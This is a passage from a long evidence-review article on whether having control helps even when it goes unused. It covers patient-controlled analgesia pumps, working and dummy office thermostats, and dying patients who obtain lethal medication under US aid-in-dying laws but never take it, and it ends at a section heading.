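Hospital staff decide how much drug each press delivers and set a lockout period after each dose, during which further presses give nothing. They can also limit the total dose over one hour or four. According to Halliwell's *Patient-controlled analgesia*, a chapter of an Australian and New Zealand handbook on acute pain, trials most often use a dose of 1 milligram of morphine with a lockout of 5 to 10 minutes. With a 1-milligram dose and a 10-minute lockout, a patient who presses constantly gets 6 milligrams an hour. If staff have also set a four-hour limit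 of 20 milligrams, the same patient reaches it after a little over three hours and must then wait.

The dose has to be large enough to relieve pain but small enough to be safe. Halliwell describes a 1989 study by Owen and colleagues in which 21 patients received doses of 0.5, 1 or 2 milligrams. Most of those on the smallest dose could not get adequate relief, while the largest often slowed patients' breathing too much. Patients can make up for a weak dose by pressing more often, but only up to a point. Owen's patients averaged about four presses an hour even when they were uncomfortable and the pump would have given them more. Pressing seems to be a burden for patients, as it is in the worked example of the minimax hypothesis.

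The lockout gives each dose time to act before the patient can take another. According to *IV Patient Controlled Analgesia* (2019) from ASRA, an American society of pain specialists, drowsiness is a second safeguard, because a patient who has taken too much gets sleepy and stops pressing the button. Some hospitals add a constant background infusion, which keeps running while the patient sleeps. In the trials Halliwell reviews, this more than quadrupled the odds of dangerously weak breathing without improving pain relief. Relatives who press the button for a sleeping patient also remove the safeguard of drowsiness.

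During a lockout, pressing the button does nothing, so it is briefly a sham control. Physician's Weekly reports a trial of 125 children and teenagers in which some had a button with a light that showed whether the pump was in lockout. These patients used more opioid than those without the light but were not significantly more satisfied with their pain relief (p = 0.11).

### Less drug in some trials, less pain in others

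The claim that control cuts drug use comes largely from a study that Harlan Hill, Richard Chapman and colleagues published in 1990. Their patients had received bone marrow transplants at a cancer centre in Seattle, a treatment that leaves many people with painful sores in the mouth and digestive tract for two or three weeks. Twenty-six patients gave themselves morphine by pressing a button, and 32 received the standard continuous infusion at a rate set by staff. The two groups reported equal pain, but the patients with the button used 53% as much morphine.

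Part of that reduction came from stopping sooner. According to the Associated Press report *Cancer Patients Who Can Control Morphine Dosage Use Less*, patients with the button used morphine for about 13 days on average, compared with more than 17 days in the other group. If the 53% covers the whole course of treatment, patients with the button used roughly 70% as much per day as the others. Choosing each dose may have made it easier for them to stop. But patients and staff decided together when to stop, so the shorter course may also reflect those conversations.

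In a 1991 follow-up, Hill's group compared doses from a button with a steady infusion that patients could adjust themselves. Patients had control in both cases, so the study shows which kind of pump suits them better but not the effect of having control.

Hill's group also found the 1990 study's pattern in younger patients. An earlier edition of the handbook *Acute Pain Management* describes a 1991 trial by Mackie, Coda and Hill in which cancer patients aged 12 to 18 got similar relief from a button and an infusion, but took less morphine and had fewer side effects with the button. Clarkson and colleagues pooled trials of this kind in *Interventions for treating oral mucositis for patients with cancer receiving treatment*, a 2010 review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found no difference in average pain, but the pain lasted 1.9 days less with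 a button.

The largest body of evidence concerns surgery. In Cochrane's *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia*, McNicol, Ferguson and Hudcova (2015) combined 49 trials with 3,412 patients. Patients who could press a button on a pump for a dose reported less pain but took more of the drug than those without a pump, who mostly got morphine injected into a muscle when they asked for it.

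Comparisons between two types of epidural are closer to Hill's design. An epidural delivers painkillers through a thin tube next to the membrane around the spinal cord. Van Samkar, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Patient-Controlled versus Continuous Epidural Analgesia in Adult Surgical Patients*, reviewed six trials with 480 patients. Some patients had only a steady infusion, while others had a slower infusion and a button for extra doses.

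| Treatment without a button | Pain with a button | Drug use with a button |
|---|---|---|
| Steady morphine infusion for mouth sores in cancer care | No detectable difference | 0.65 milligrams an hour less |
| Steady epidural infusion after surgery | Lower in two of six trials, similar in four | 28% to 40% less in four of six trials |
| Injections on request after surgery | 9 points lower out of 100 over the first day | About 7 milligrams more over the first day |

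So whether the button raises or lowers drug use seems to depend on the treatment it replaces. An infusion delivers painkiller at the same rate whether the patient is in severe pain, asleep or nearly recovered. To cover the worst pain, staff have to set the rate higher than the patient needs at other times. A patient with a button can skip the extra doses. Patients who have to request injections may be in pain for an hour before getting one. With a button, they can take doses during that wait, so they end up taking more. Neither Hill's study nor the Cochrane review of surgery found both less pain and less drug use.

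Having to choose each dose can also make pain relief worse. In one of the epidural trials, pain during movement was 3.4 on a ten-point scale for patients with a button, compared with 1.9 for those on the steady infusion. Van Samkar and colleagues note that a dose takes time to work, so patients have to press the button well before they turn over in bed, which is hard to do when they have been asleep.

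#### How large the benefit is

A difference of 9 points out of 100 is small, and not every review has found one. According to Cochrane, Ballantyne and colleagues found in 1992 that patients strongly preferred PCA and had slightly less pain with it but used about the same amount of painkiller, and Walder and colleagues found no significant difference in pain in 2001. Cochrane's own 2006 version, with 55 trials, found a benefit, but Ebell (2007) called its clinical importance "marginal" in *Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Postoperative Pain*, a summary for family doctors.

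The benefit shrinks further when patients without PCA get fast or well-planned treatment. Oon and colleagues pooled eight trials with 1,490 patients in emergency departments and found no significant difference in pain between patients with and without PCA (p = 0.25). In seven of the trials, the patients without PCA received morphine injected into a vein, which acts faster than an injection into muscle. For adults after surgery, a meta-analysis for the American Society of Anesthesiologists likewise found PCA no better at relieving pain than opioids that nurses gave into a vein, according to *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids*.

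Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, combined nine trials with 726 patients who had a knee or hip replaced. They found little or no difference in pain at rest between opioids taken by mouth and opioids from a patient-controlled pump.

Patients with and without a patient-controlled pump differ more in satisfaction than in pain. In the 11 surgical trials that counted satisfied patients, 81% of those with the pump were satisfied, compared with 61% of those without it. Oon and colleagues also found that patients with the pump were more satisfied, although their pain was about the same. Patients may prefer the pump because they like being in control, but they also avoid needles in the muscle and don't have to wait for a nurse, and nobody in these trials was blind to the treatment.

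### Other explanations for the benefit

Patients who can press a button for painkillers differ from other patients in how much drug they get, how soon they get it and how much they depend on nurses. Any of these differences could produce the benefit that people attribute to control.

The simplest explanation for the lower pain after surgery is the extra morphine. In the Cochrane review, patients who controlled their own doses took about 7 milligrams more in the first day, or seven more doses at the usual setting. *The effectiveness of an oral opioid rescue medication algorithm* compared two groups of hip replacement patients. Those with a pump also took more opioid than those given tablets on request, and they had a lower peak of pain and less pain when they moved. Pain at rest and overall satisfaction did not differ.

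Timing also matters. *Satisfaction with Patient-Controlled Analgesia*, a study of surgical patients, credits the pump with shortening the time between feeling pain and getting a drug. Without a pump, a patient has to call a nurse, who may be with somebody else, and then wait while the nurse fetches the drug and prepares the injection. If this delay makes ordinary care worse, the pump's advantage should shrink as nurses become easier to reach.

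In a 2006 meta-analysis of ten trials with 666 patients after heart surgery, Bainbridge and colleagues found no difference in pain at 24 hours between patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) and painkillers given by nurses, but PCA relieved pain better at 48 hours. Nurses probably watch heart patients more closely on the first day than on the second. Halliwell concludes that ordinary care may work as well as a pump where there are plenty of nurses.

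That finding does not rule out a benefit from control, because a patient whose nurse always comes at once also has control over pain relief. The call bell then works almost like the pump's button, so we learn little about the benefit of control by comparing them. The finding does suggest that patients don't need to operate the equipment themselves. Sechzer's 1968 arrangement, in which a nurse gave small doses on demand, may have had most of what makes PCA work.

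#### Why yoking does not solve the problem

Researchers could yoke each patient without a button to one who has it, giving both the same doses at the same times. Yoking works well for noise or shock, which the experimenter delivers, but badly for pain after surgery, because the patient's own body produces it. A patient who presses the button before getting out of bed gets morphine when it is most useful, whereas the yoked patient might get it while dozing. The yoked patient could well have more pain on the same total dose because of poor timing, so the comparison would not show whether feeling in control eases pain.

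Researchers could instead give two groups the same infusion and give one group a button that does nothing, so that only the patients' beliefs differ. Doctors object to this on ethical grounds. Oon and colleagues explain that blinding patients in the emergency trials would have meant giving people in severe pain a pump that delivered sham doses, which researchers thought unethical.

In *Postoperative patient-controlled analgesia (PCA)*, Zukerman, Benyamini and colleagues (2003), working in Israel, compared three groups of surgical patients. One group had ordinary PCA, one had a continuous infusion, and one believed they had PCA but had no control. The patients with real PCA used less morphine than those on the infusion but reported more pain. The patients with sham control fell between the other two groups on both measures.

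Pain therefore followed the amount of morphine, and there is no sign that believing in the button relieved pain by itself. However, the sham group's morphine use matched neither of the other groups', so the difference in dose could hide a small effect of belief.

Patients with real PCA were somewhat more satisfied than the others despite having more pain, which is some of the better evidence that patients value real control for its own sake. Those with sham control were the least satisfied. Sham control had reduced arousal in Geer's shock experiment and panic in the first carbon dioxide study, but those sessions lasted minutes. A surgical patient who keeps pressing the button for hours has many more chances to notice that nothing happens. Hellwig and Boerstra see the same risk in dummy thermostats. However, the satisfaction results don't show whether these patients discovered the deception.

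Zukerman and colleagues also found that patients who were generally anxious, or who had a stronger wish for control, did not respond differently to PCA.

### What patients value about the button

Most trials of PCA record patients' pain and satisfaction, but not what the button means to them. In *Is patient-controlled analgesia controlled by the patient?*, Taylor, Hall and Salmon (1996) interviewed 26 patients soon after staff removed their pumps, to test the conventional view that patients like PCA because it gives them control over their treatment.

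Patients seldom described PCA as a way of gaining control and generally did not value it for that. They liked being able to get relief without having to tell a nurse they were in pain or persuade anyone to help. Some also had complaints, and PCA strained relations with nurses when either the patient or the nurse wanted the nurse to take charge of pain relief. Burger's argument that control can be unwelcome fits the patients who thought managing their pain was someone else's job.

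These interviews don't show that control is irrelevant. By the definition in Maier and Seligman's work, someone who can get morphine without asking has more control than someone whose relief depends on a busy nurse, so the patients may have been describing the benefits of control in their own words. But they valued avoiding a particular awkward conversation, and for much the same reason they would probably have valued a nurse who offered painkillers before they asked.

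Patients who have not yet used a pump hold similar views. In *Patients' expectations of patient-controlled analgesia* (1990), 80 people listed its likely advantages and disadvantages. They put saving nurses' time first, but also mentioned keeping control of themselves, being able to adjust the dose, quick relief and fewer injections. Their main worry was that they would see less of the nurses.

How patients rate patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) depends on how the questions are put. *Patient-controlled analgesia* (Chumbley, 1998) reports the results of a questionnaire completed by 200 patients who had used a pump. When the questions were simple and general, patients said they were highly satisfied and felt in control of their pain. More detailed questions brought out side effects and fears that had kept them from using the button freely. According to Halliwell's summary, about 20% worried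 about becoming addicted, 20% thought the machine could give them too much drug, and 30% thought they could give themselves too much. Chumbley concluded that it is mainly professionals, rather than patients, who see PCA in terms of control.

Chumbley (1999), in *Why do patients feel positive about patient-controlled analgesia?*, looked at how patients who felt "extremely positive" about the pump differed from the others, again in a sample of 200. Feeling in control was strongly linked to being extremely positive, but the link disappeared after allowing for whether patients had good pain relief, worried about taking too much, or felt "peculiar in the head".

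That result is weaker evidence against control than it looks, because control may make patients happy by giving them better relief and fewer worries. If so, two patients with equal relief and equal worries would be equally happy however much control they had, and the analysis would show no link between control and happiness. The result does count against the idea that patients enjoy control for its own sake.

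Hall and Salmon worked on all three studies, so the agreement between the interviews and the questionnaires is not fully independent. Other studies conflict on whether patients do better with PCA if they believe their health depends on their own actions. *Postoperative analgesia and patient satisfaction*, an editorial, cites a study in which such patients had less pain and were more satisfied with the pump. A later study by Brandner and colleagues, which *Acute Pain Management* summarises, found no link between this belief and pain, satisfaction or use of the button.

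### Patients who seldom press

The patients most relevant to unused control are those who have a working pump but rarely use it. Some simply have little pain. *Perioperative Factors Associated with 48-Hour Postoperative Oxycodone Requirement After Gastrointestinal Surgery* compares heavier and lighter users of oxycodone, another opioid, delivered through a pump. In the first two days, the heavier users took a median of 42 milligrams and the lighter users 31. The heavier users also had more pain, both at rest and when moving, and 44% of them needed additional painkillers, compared with 21% of the lighter users.

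This is not evidence that an unused button relieves pain, because patients press when they hurt, and those who hurt less press less. The lighter users were still taking a good deal of the drug, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use more or less. Patients also press for other reasons. Halliwell cites a study of 117 patients by Katz and colleagues in which frequent pressing was associated with anxiety and intrusive thoughts as well as with pain.

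Other patients leave the button alone while in considerable pain. *Satisfaction with Patient-Controlled Analgesia* mentions that 15% of patients who rated their pain above 5 out of 10 in the first four hours after surgery did not want to press the button. The fears in Chumbley's questionnaire are one likely reason. These patients have control available, and perhaps know it works, but fear of using it leaves them in pain. A nurse who counted presses could not tell them from comfortable patients, just as a count of opened windows in the Amman offices would not separate contented workers from deterred ones.

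The low-use patients therefore include both people who did not need the button and people it did not help, so their average pain is weak evidence of the button's effect on them.

A better test would use an operation after which most people need very little pain relief. Researchers could randomly give half the patients a working pump and tell the other half that a nurse will bring a painkiller if they ask, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never pressed the button. Both groups would take little morphine, so the dose could explain little of any difference. The most useful measure would be how anxious patients felt while they waited for the anaesthetic to wear off. Under Miller's minimax hypothesis, the pump should calm those who expect severe pain. It might make other patients more anxious if being given the pump leads them to expect pain for the first time.

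## Office thermostats that work, and ones that do nothing

An office worker may sit near the same thermostat for years and hardly touch it, whereas a surgical patient may press the button on a pain-relief pump several times an hour for a day or two. Control over temperature should matter less to most office workers than control over pain does to a patient, because they expect nothing worse than a chilly morning or a stuffy afternoon and can usually put on a jumper. But their discomfort can last for months, and unlike volunteers in an experiment, they aren't putting up with it to help a researcher.

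### Believing that the temperature can change

People in buildings with windows that open tend to accept a wider range of temperatures than people in air-conditioned buildings. In *Experimental study of the influence of anticipated control on human thermal sensation*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2014) tested whether a sense of control could explain this. They kept the conditions in a climate chamber the same and varied only what people believed about their control over them.

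When the chamber was neutral to warm, people who expected to be able to control the temperature felt 0.4 to 0.5 points cooler and rated their comfort 0.3 to 0.4 points higher. Researchers usually measure how warm people feel on a scale from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot). As a rule of thumb, one degree Celsius shifts the rating by a third to a half of a point, so the belief had roughly the same effect as cooling the room by 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. The chamber never got cooler, so physical cooling can't explain the improvement, whether or not anybody tried the control.

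Having to pay for the cooling made no significant difference. This is slight evidence against part of the worked example of the minimax hypothesis, in which a button gives less relief when pressing it has a bigger drawback. But the payment may have been too small to matter to someone in a hot room.

Telling people that they have control can also backfire. In *Effect of perceived control on human thermal comfort in heated environments*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had 24 people spend two hours in a room at 18 °C. They first told the volunteers that nobody could adjust the temperature, and later that the volunteers could, though in fact it could not change. People who strongly expected a comfortable room felt better once they thought they had control. People with low expectations became less tolerant of the cold and ended up uncomfortable. This may be because, as Burger argues, control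 can make people attend to something they would rather ignore. The order of the experiment could also have contributed, since the period with supposed control came last, when people had been sitting in a cool room the longest.

In an experiment for a 2016 doctoral thesis, Atze Boerstra had volunteers work in a room at 28 °C with a desk fan they could adjust. In a second session, researchers in the next room controlled the fans, exactly repeating each person's earlier settings. Volunteers felt more in control in the first session but were no more comfortable, though about two-thirds preferred the first session.

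Participants also did better at arithmetic in the session without control, by 10.4 percentage points for addition and 8.2 for multiplication. Boerstra suggested that operating a fan takes up some of the working memory needed for arithmetic. But the session without control had to come second because it used settings recorded in the first, so practice may explain the improvement.

The two experiments may have had different results because Boerstra's volunteers had the breeze they had chosen in both sessions, which left little discomfort for a sense of control to relieve. By contrast, the people in the climate chamber got relief from the heat only through what they believed.

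### Having a thermostat and using it

Paciuk, whose 1990 scheme separated available, exercised and perceived control, found that office workers with more controls were more comfortable and more satisfied, but those who adjusted their controls relatively often were slightly less so. Al-Atrash, Hellwig and Wagner (2022) cite this result in *Indoor environment in office buildings*, a fuller account of their survey in Amman. People who are too cold have more reason to turn up a thermostat, so the result doesn't mean that using one makes people uncomfortable.

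Office workers in Amman who felt more in control also tended to be more comfortable, with a correlation of 0.45 across the year. Most workers made few adjustments. In spring, "no adjustment" made up 62% of the answers in shared and open-plan offices and 44% in private ones. The reasons for leaving a control alone varied with the season and the type of office. In private offices in summer, 93% of the reasons amounted to having no need to change anything. In open-plan offices in winter, that share was 40%, and another 54% amounted to expecting that an adjustment wouldn't work. People who expected adjustments to fail rated their control about one point lower on a five-point scale than people who had no need to change anything.

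In Boerstra's survey of 236 workers in nine Dutch office buildings, those who used their thermostat less than once a month or never felt less control over the winter temperature than those who used it more often. Most of the workers had an adjustable thermostat and a window that opened, yet only 31% were satisfied with the control they had. These results seem at first to count against the value of unused control.

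The thermostats themselves may explain much of this. When Boerstra's team turned them up, the rooms warmed by 0.2 to 2.5 degrees an hour. At the slowest rate, a room takes five hours to warm by one degree, so a worker who turns up the thermostat at nine in the morning waits until two in the afternoon. Workers' estimates of how fast their thermostats worked closely followed the measurements, so many who rarely touched one may have tried it and learned that it was hardly worth the trouble. Workers also felt less control where their organisation banned them from using the controls.

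Comfort therefore seems to be linked more to having a control that people expect to work than to using it. But these surveys measured comfort and control at the same time, and comfortable people may overrate a thermostat they have had no reason to test.

### Whether better buildings explain the link

People with more control often work in different buildings from people with less, which could explain why they are more comfortable. Hellwig and Boerstra describe a German survey of 4,596 office workers. In offices with radiators and windows that opened, 87% felt they had control over temperature and air movement. In sealed offices with central air conditioning, only 7% felt they had control over air movement. The workers in sealed offices were dissatisfied more often, but they also breathed different air and may have sat farther from a window.

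Boerstra also analysed a database of 1,612 workers in 21 Dutch buildings, adjusting for which building each person worked in. People who felt more in control were more comfortable, and those with little or no control were 2.5 times as likely to report symptoms of "sick building syndrome", such as headaches that people blame on the building. In the nine-building survey, Boerstra found the link with comfort but not with symptoms. Comparisons within a building can also mislead, because workers farther from the outside wall felt less control and probably also had less daylight and a worse view.

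Studies of other buildings have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* describes a study by Yun and colleagues of 77 people in seven South Korean university buildings. People who felt more in control tended to find the temperature more acceptable, but they could change it with a thermostat in only some of the buildings.

In Beijing, people who could control the heating in their own flats were content at lower temperatures and rated their comfort more highly, according to *A field study to validate the positive effects of individual control* (2014). Individual control also let them lower their heating bills by keeping their flats cooler, and the savings could have made them content with lower temperatures whether or not they felt in control.

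People's expectations may matter as much as the control they have. In *Cognitive Appraisals Affect Both Embodiment of Thermal Sensation*, researchers asked 166 people to recall an occasion when they had noticed the temperature. Whether people had expected the temperature predicted how warm or cold they had felt (p = 0.006), but how much control they thought they had did not (p = 0.61). Memories of one occasion are weak evidence about daily life in an office. Still, the Amman workers also tended to feel less control when they lacked something they wanted, such as a window that opened.

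Only the experiments rule out differences between buildings as an explanation, and their results conflict. They suggest that believing one has control can make a room feel better, but not that this happens for everyone or explains most of the link in the surveys.

### Dummy thermostats

In January 2003 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that many office thermostats were fakes. According to PLANSPONSOR's summary of that report, *Thermostats Give Office Workers "Cold Shoulder"* (2003), one expert put the share of fakes as high as 90%, while others put it at about 2%. Even some companies renting the offices did not know their thermostats were fake.

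The most cited figure on dummy thermostats comes from ACHR News (2003), a trade paper for the heating and cooling industry. It asked visitors to its website whether they had ever installed one, and 51 of the 70 who answered said yes. People who had installed one were probably more likely to answer. Even an accurate result would not show what share of thermostats are dummies, because someone who had installed one dummy in a thousand thermostats would count as a yes.

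Later writers have overstated the poll's value as evidence. Prindle Institute's *The White Lies of Everyday Placebos*, an article on the ethics of such deceptions, describes the 70 as employers and adds that dummy thermostats cut service calls by over 75%, a figure that ACHR News did not report. Dummy thermostats exist, but nobody seems to know how common they are.

Several installers told ACHR News that dummy thermostats worked. Greg Perakes, an instructor in Tennessee, recalled a shop employee who always complained of being hot. He and his colleagues gave her a thermostat whose air line ended inside a beam, so she heard a hiss when she adjusted it. She never complained again.

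She had some apparent evidence that her control worked, as did Geer's volunteers, who pressed a switch and got shorter shocks. Similarly, somebody who feels hot may turn the dial, start to sweat, fetch a cold drink and draw the curtains, then credit the thermostat for feeling better. Many pedestrian crossing buttons in New York do nothing either, but the light eventually changes, so pressing one seems to work.

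Another installer, Langless, described a case closer to unused control. After a renovation, staff kept asking for temperature changes even though the system held the temperature within a degree or two. The installers put a dummy beside the real thermostat and gave the floor manager the key, so that staff needed the manager's permission to adjust it. The calls stopped, and as far as Langless knew the dummy was still there 16 years later.

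Most of the staff there probably never touched the dummy thermostat, and may have been content just to know that someone could adjust it. But they may also have stopped asking because they now had to go through their manager. Nobody compared the staff's comfort before and after.

### When people know that a control does not work

The same article quotes Dan Int-Hout, an engineer who saw some use for dummy thermostats but warned, "Sooner or later they figure it out." No study seems to have measured office workers' comfort or trust before and after they discovered that a thermostat was fake. The nearest evidence concerns real controls that people know they can't use.

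Kwon, Remøy and colleagues (2019), in *Personal control and environmental user satisfaction in office buildings*, surveyed 579 people in five Dutch offices. For each kind of control, people could say they had complete control, partial control, no control (the device was there but they could not use it) or no device. The table shows, in standard errors, how far the number of people satisfied with the temperature in each group was above or below the number expected if heating control made no difference. Chance alone seldom produces a value above 2 or below −2.

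| Control over heating | Spring and autumn | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Partial | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Device present but unusable | −3.4 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| No device | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The signs of these values show that people with an unusable device were less satisfied than average in every season, while people with no device were more satisfied than average. The values can't be used to rank the groups by satisfaction, because they depend partly on how many people were in each group. An unusable thermostat may remind people of what they are missing, or suggest that managers don't trust them.

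The comparison is flawed, however, because the only building without thermostats had manual controls, including windows that opened, so some people without a device may have had another way to change the temperature. Kwon and colleagues also did not measure the temperature before and after people used their controls. The pattern was partly reversed for daylight, since in winter people with no sunshades were less satisfied than people with sunshades they could not operate. Control also mattered less where automation worked well. People with no control device for ventilation were more satisfied than average with the air quality all year.

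Kwon and colleagues cite research by Karjalainen and Koistinen, who found little difference in satisfaction between an office with thermostats and one with tighter limits on control, because people did not notice whether their thermostats worked. A working thermostat is hard to tell from a dummy if it takes five hours to raise the temperature by one degree.

People who believe in a sham control may also trust the system behind it more. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which buttons that supposedly regulated social media content increased people's feelings of control and their trust in the system. People may lose that trust if they learn that the control is a sham.

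Office workers have years to find out that a thermostat does nothing. One of them may turn the dial all the way up on a cold day, notice no change, and tell colleagues who have never touched it. Those colleagues can then lose the stress relief too.

A sense of control over working devices may last longer. Among 30 Amman workers who answered in all four seasons, ratings of control did not differ significantly between seasons. However, the survey followed them for no more than a year and could not show how they would have felt in the same offices without the controls.

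## Lethal medication that dying patients obtain and never take

Some dying patients in the United States can control when they die by taking a prescribed lethal drug. Many of them obtain the prescription but die of their illness without using it.

Oregon was the first state to let dying patients obtain lethal medication. Its Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, is open to adults whom two doctors judge able to make their own medical decisions and likely to die of an illness within six months. A patient has to ask twice aloud and once in writing, with 15 days between the spoken requests (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, 2008). Patients with less than 15 days to live have been able to skip the wait since 2020, and people from other states have been able to apply since 2023 (Oregon Health Authority, *Oregon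 Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary*, 2026). The patient or a representative can collect the drug and keep it at home. The patient alone then decides whether and when to take it, without consulting the doctor again (*Assisted dying*, an English doctor's review of such laws).

KFF Health News estimated that by September 2026 almost a third of Americans would live where the law lets dying patients obtain lethal medication (*By September, nearly a third of Americans will live in states*, 2026).

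### How many people never take the drug

Doctors wrote 637 prescriptions under the Oregon law in 2025. That year 400 people died from taking the drug, 42 of them with prescriptions from earlier years. The California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026) gives the same kind of figures. The table shows the outcomes for people who received a prescription in 2025, as of early 2026, when each state compiled its report.

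| Outcome | Oregon | California |
|---|---|---|
| Died from taking the drug | 358 | 1,159 |
| Died without taking it | 100 | 300 |
| Died, but the state does not know whether they took it | 80 | 154 |
| State does not know whether they have died | 99 | 226 |
| All prescriptions | 637 | 1,839 |

Since 1998, 5,520 people have received a prescription in Oregon, and 3,691 of them (67%) have died from the drug. In California, the figure since 2016 is 6,758 of 10,213 (66%). Totals like these are probably the source of the common statement that about a third of patients choose not to take the drug, which appears in UCLA Health's patient guide *Aid in Dying Options*.

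But the remaining third includes people who are still alive and people whose outcome the state never learned. Of the 538 Oregon patients in the table who were known to have died, 100 had not taken the drug and another 80 may not have, so between 19% and 33% never took it. The same calculation for California gives 19% to 28%.

Not all of these people decided against taking the drug. The UCLA guide lists several reasons for not taking it, including a change of mind, well-controlled symptoms, and remaining unsure what to do. Some patients may never have collected it from the pharmacy.

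### A real power, often held for a short time

Unlike the dial in the first panic experiment, the Oregon drug almost always works. Of the people who have taken it, 3,691 have died and nine have regained consciousness. Because taking it is final, patients can't try it once to reassure themselves, as an office worker can with a thermostat. They also have stronger reasons not to use it than a wish to please an experimenter.

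Patients have this control for much longer than a laboratory session, though often not for long. Among people who died from the drug in Oregon in 2025, the median time from first request to death was 24 days. Someone who waited the full 15 days for the prescription and died on the 24th day had it for nine days at most. But 24 of the 400 who died had lived more than six months after receiving the prescription, and one person died almost seven years after first asking. The state doesn't publish these times for people who never took the drug, so it is unclear how long they typically had the prescription.

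### Peace of mind, as doctors and relatives describe it

Doctors who work with these patients often say that the option brings relief even to those who don't use it. In The ASCO Post's *Examining the Impact of Death With Dignity Legislation*, the oncologist Charles Blanke says that patients were grateful for the option whether or not they took the drug, and that none regretted taking part. At a Seattle cancer centre, 24 of 40 patients with prescriptions took the drug and 16 died of their disease, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Medical News Today reports that, according to the centre's doctors, patients and families were grateful whether or not the drug was used.

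Canadian health workers describe something similar, although in Canada a doctor or nurse usually gives the drug. One worker interviewed for *What's suffering got to do with it?* said that patients feel at peace once they are approved for an assisted death, "even if they're not going to choose it". Another described "massive suffering" among people the assessors turned down.

On the website of Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for aid-in-dying laws, a daughter writes about her father, who died of brain cancer ten weeks after his diagnosis. She believes that having the lethal drug gave him peace of mind, though he never took it. She may well be right, but relatives give these accounts after the death, when they are grieving and have good reason to remember it as peaceful. A campaign group is also unlikely to publish the story of a patient whom the drug made more anxious.

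Doctors and lawyers have also presented the claim as an established finding. Orentlicher, Pope and Rich (2016), in *Clinical Criteria for Physician Aid in Dying*, state that patients' quality of life improves with "mere receipt (not ingestion) of the prescription". Their only cited source is *Oregonians' Reasons for Requesting Physician Aid in Dying* (2009), by Ganzini and the same two colleagues. In that survey, 56 people who had asked for the drug or contacted an advocacy organisation rated the importance of 29 reasons for their interest. They were more worried about future pain and loss of autonomy than about their current symptoms, according to *Is fear the motivation for physician aid in dying?*, a news report on the survey. If the minimax hypothesis is right, an available exit should calm these fears. But people's reasons for wanting the drug don't show whether they felt better once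 they had it.

### What researchers have measured

The 2008 study by Ganzini and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement. A psychologist visited 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for the drug or contacted Compassion & Choices about it, and gave them standard questionnaires. After 42 of them had died, the researchers compared 18 who had received a prescription with 22 who had not. Higher scores are worse on every scale in the table.

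| Measure | Prescription | No prescription | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Depression (0 to 21) | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.19 |
| Hopelessness (0 to 20) | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| Desire to die soon (0 to 10) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0.004 |
| Suffering (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| Poor quality of life (0 to 10) | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.13 |

The people with prescriptions did better on every measure, but only their weaker desire to die is unlikely to be due to chance. That difference is large, about one standard deviation, and it surprised the researchers. It fits the idea that people who know they can end their life feel less need to do so.

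A simpler explanation, though, may be that the 18 people who received prescriptions were calm before they got the drug. The researchers questioned each person once and found out at least six months later who had received a prescription, so some of the 18 may not have had it when they answered. Oregon doctors are also not allowed to prescribe the drug to anyone whose judgment is impaired by a mental disorder, which makes depressed people less likely to get it. Only 28% of the advocacy group's eligible clients took part.

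Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't would introduce another bias. Nine of the 18 took it, including all three who met the researchers' criteria for depression. The nine who didn't take it were therefore less depressed as a group from the start, and a researcher who looked only at them might wrongly credit the prescription for their better mood.

*Quality of death and dying in patients who request physician-assisted death* (Smith, Goy and colleagues, 2011) compared relatives' ratings of 33 aspects of how someone had died. The deaths were those of 52 people who had received lethal prescriptions, 34 who had asked without success and 63 who had never asked. Nine of the 33 ratings differed between groups, whereas chance would probably produce one or two differences in a single comparison. Relatives of people with prescriptions gave higher ratings for control over surroundings,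 for having said goodbye and for having a means to end life if desired. The last of these is expected, since a lethal prescription provides such a means. Ratings of the overall quality of the death differed little.

Both studies included people who had asked for the drug and not received it. If a refusal is as distressing as the Canadian health worker said, these people are a poor baseline, because part of the gap may be the harm of being turned down. The same problem applies to the panic patients who waited for a light that would have let them use their dial but never came on.

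Two other Canadian studies are less encouraging. In *End-of-Life Symptom Burden among Patients with Cancer*, patients in Alberta who received an assisted death reported more anxiety over their last 12 months than similar patients who did not. A summary in *40th Annual CAPO Conference* reports that fear of death was higher among patients who requested an assisted death but lower among those who received one. Neither result is much evidence about unused control, because the Alberta patients with more anxiety all received an assisted death, and the conference summary does not follow the same patients from request to approval.

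### People who ask are unusual

Researchers can't ethically assign lethal prescriptions at random, so every comparison depends on who asks for one. Ganzini and colleagues cite estimates that 17% of Oregonians are potentially interested in an assisted death but only 1% to 2% request it. Those who do seem to care a lot about control. Doctors reported that 89% of the people who died from the drug in Oregon in 2025 were concerned about losing autonomy, while 37% had poor pain control or feared it. In the Associated Press' *She lived to see 'Deb's law' take effect* (2026), Deb Robertson, a terminally ill woman in Illinois, counts the days, hoping to live until the state's law takes effect.

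A prescription could bring great relief to someone like Robertson and none to a patient who would rather leave such matters to a doctor. This possibility is a reason for caution, but it isn't established. Among the Israeli surgical patients with painkiller pumps, those with a stronger wish for control didn't respond differently.

Researchers could learn more by questioning the same patients before they request the medication, after they receive the prescription and every week from then on. They could also compare people in Illinois who were dying just before its aid-in-dying law took effect in September 2026 with people who were dying just after. That comparison would still not separate the effect of having the drug from the effect of knowing that the law exists, which may matter to many patients who never ask for a prescription.

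### When the option becomes a burden

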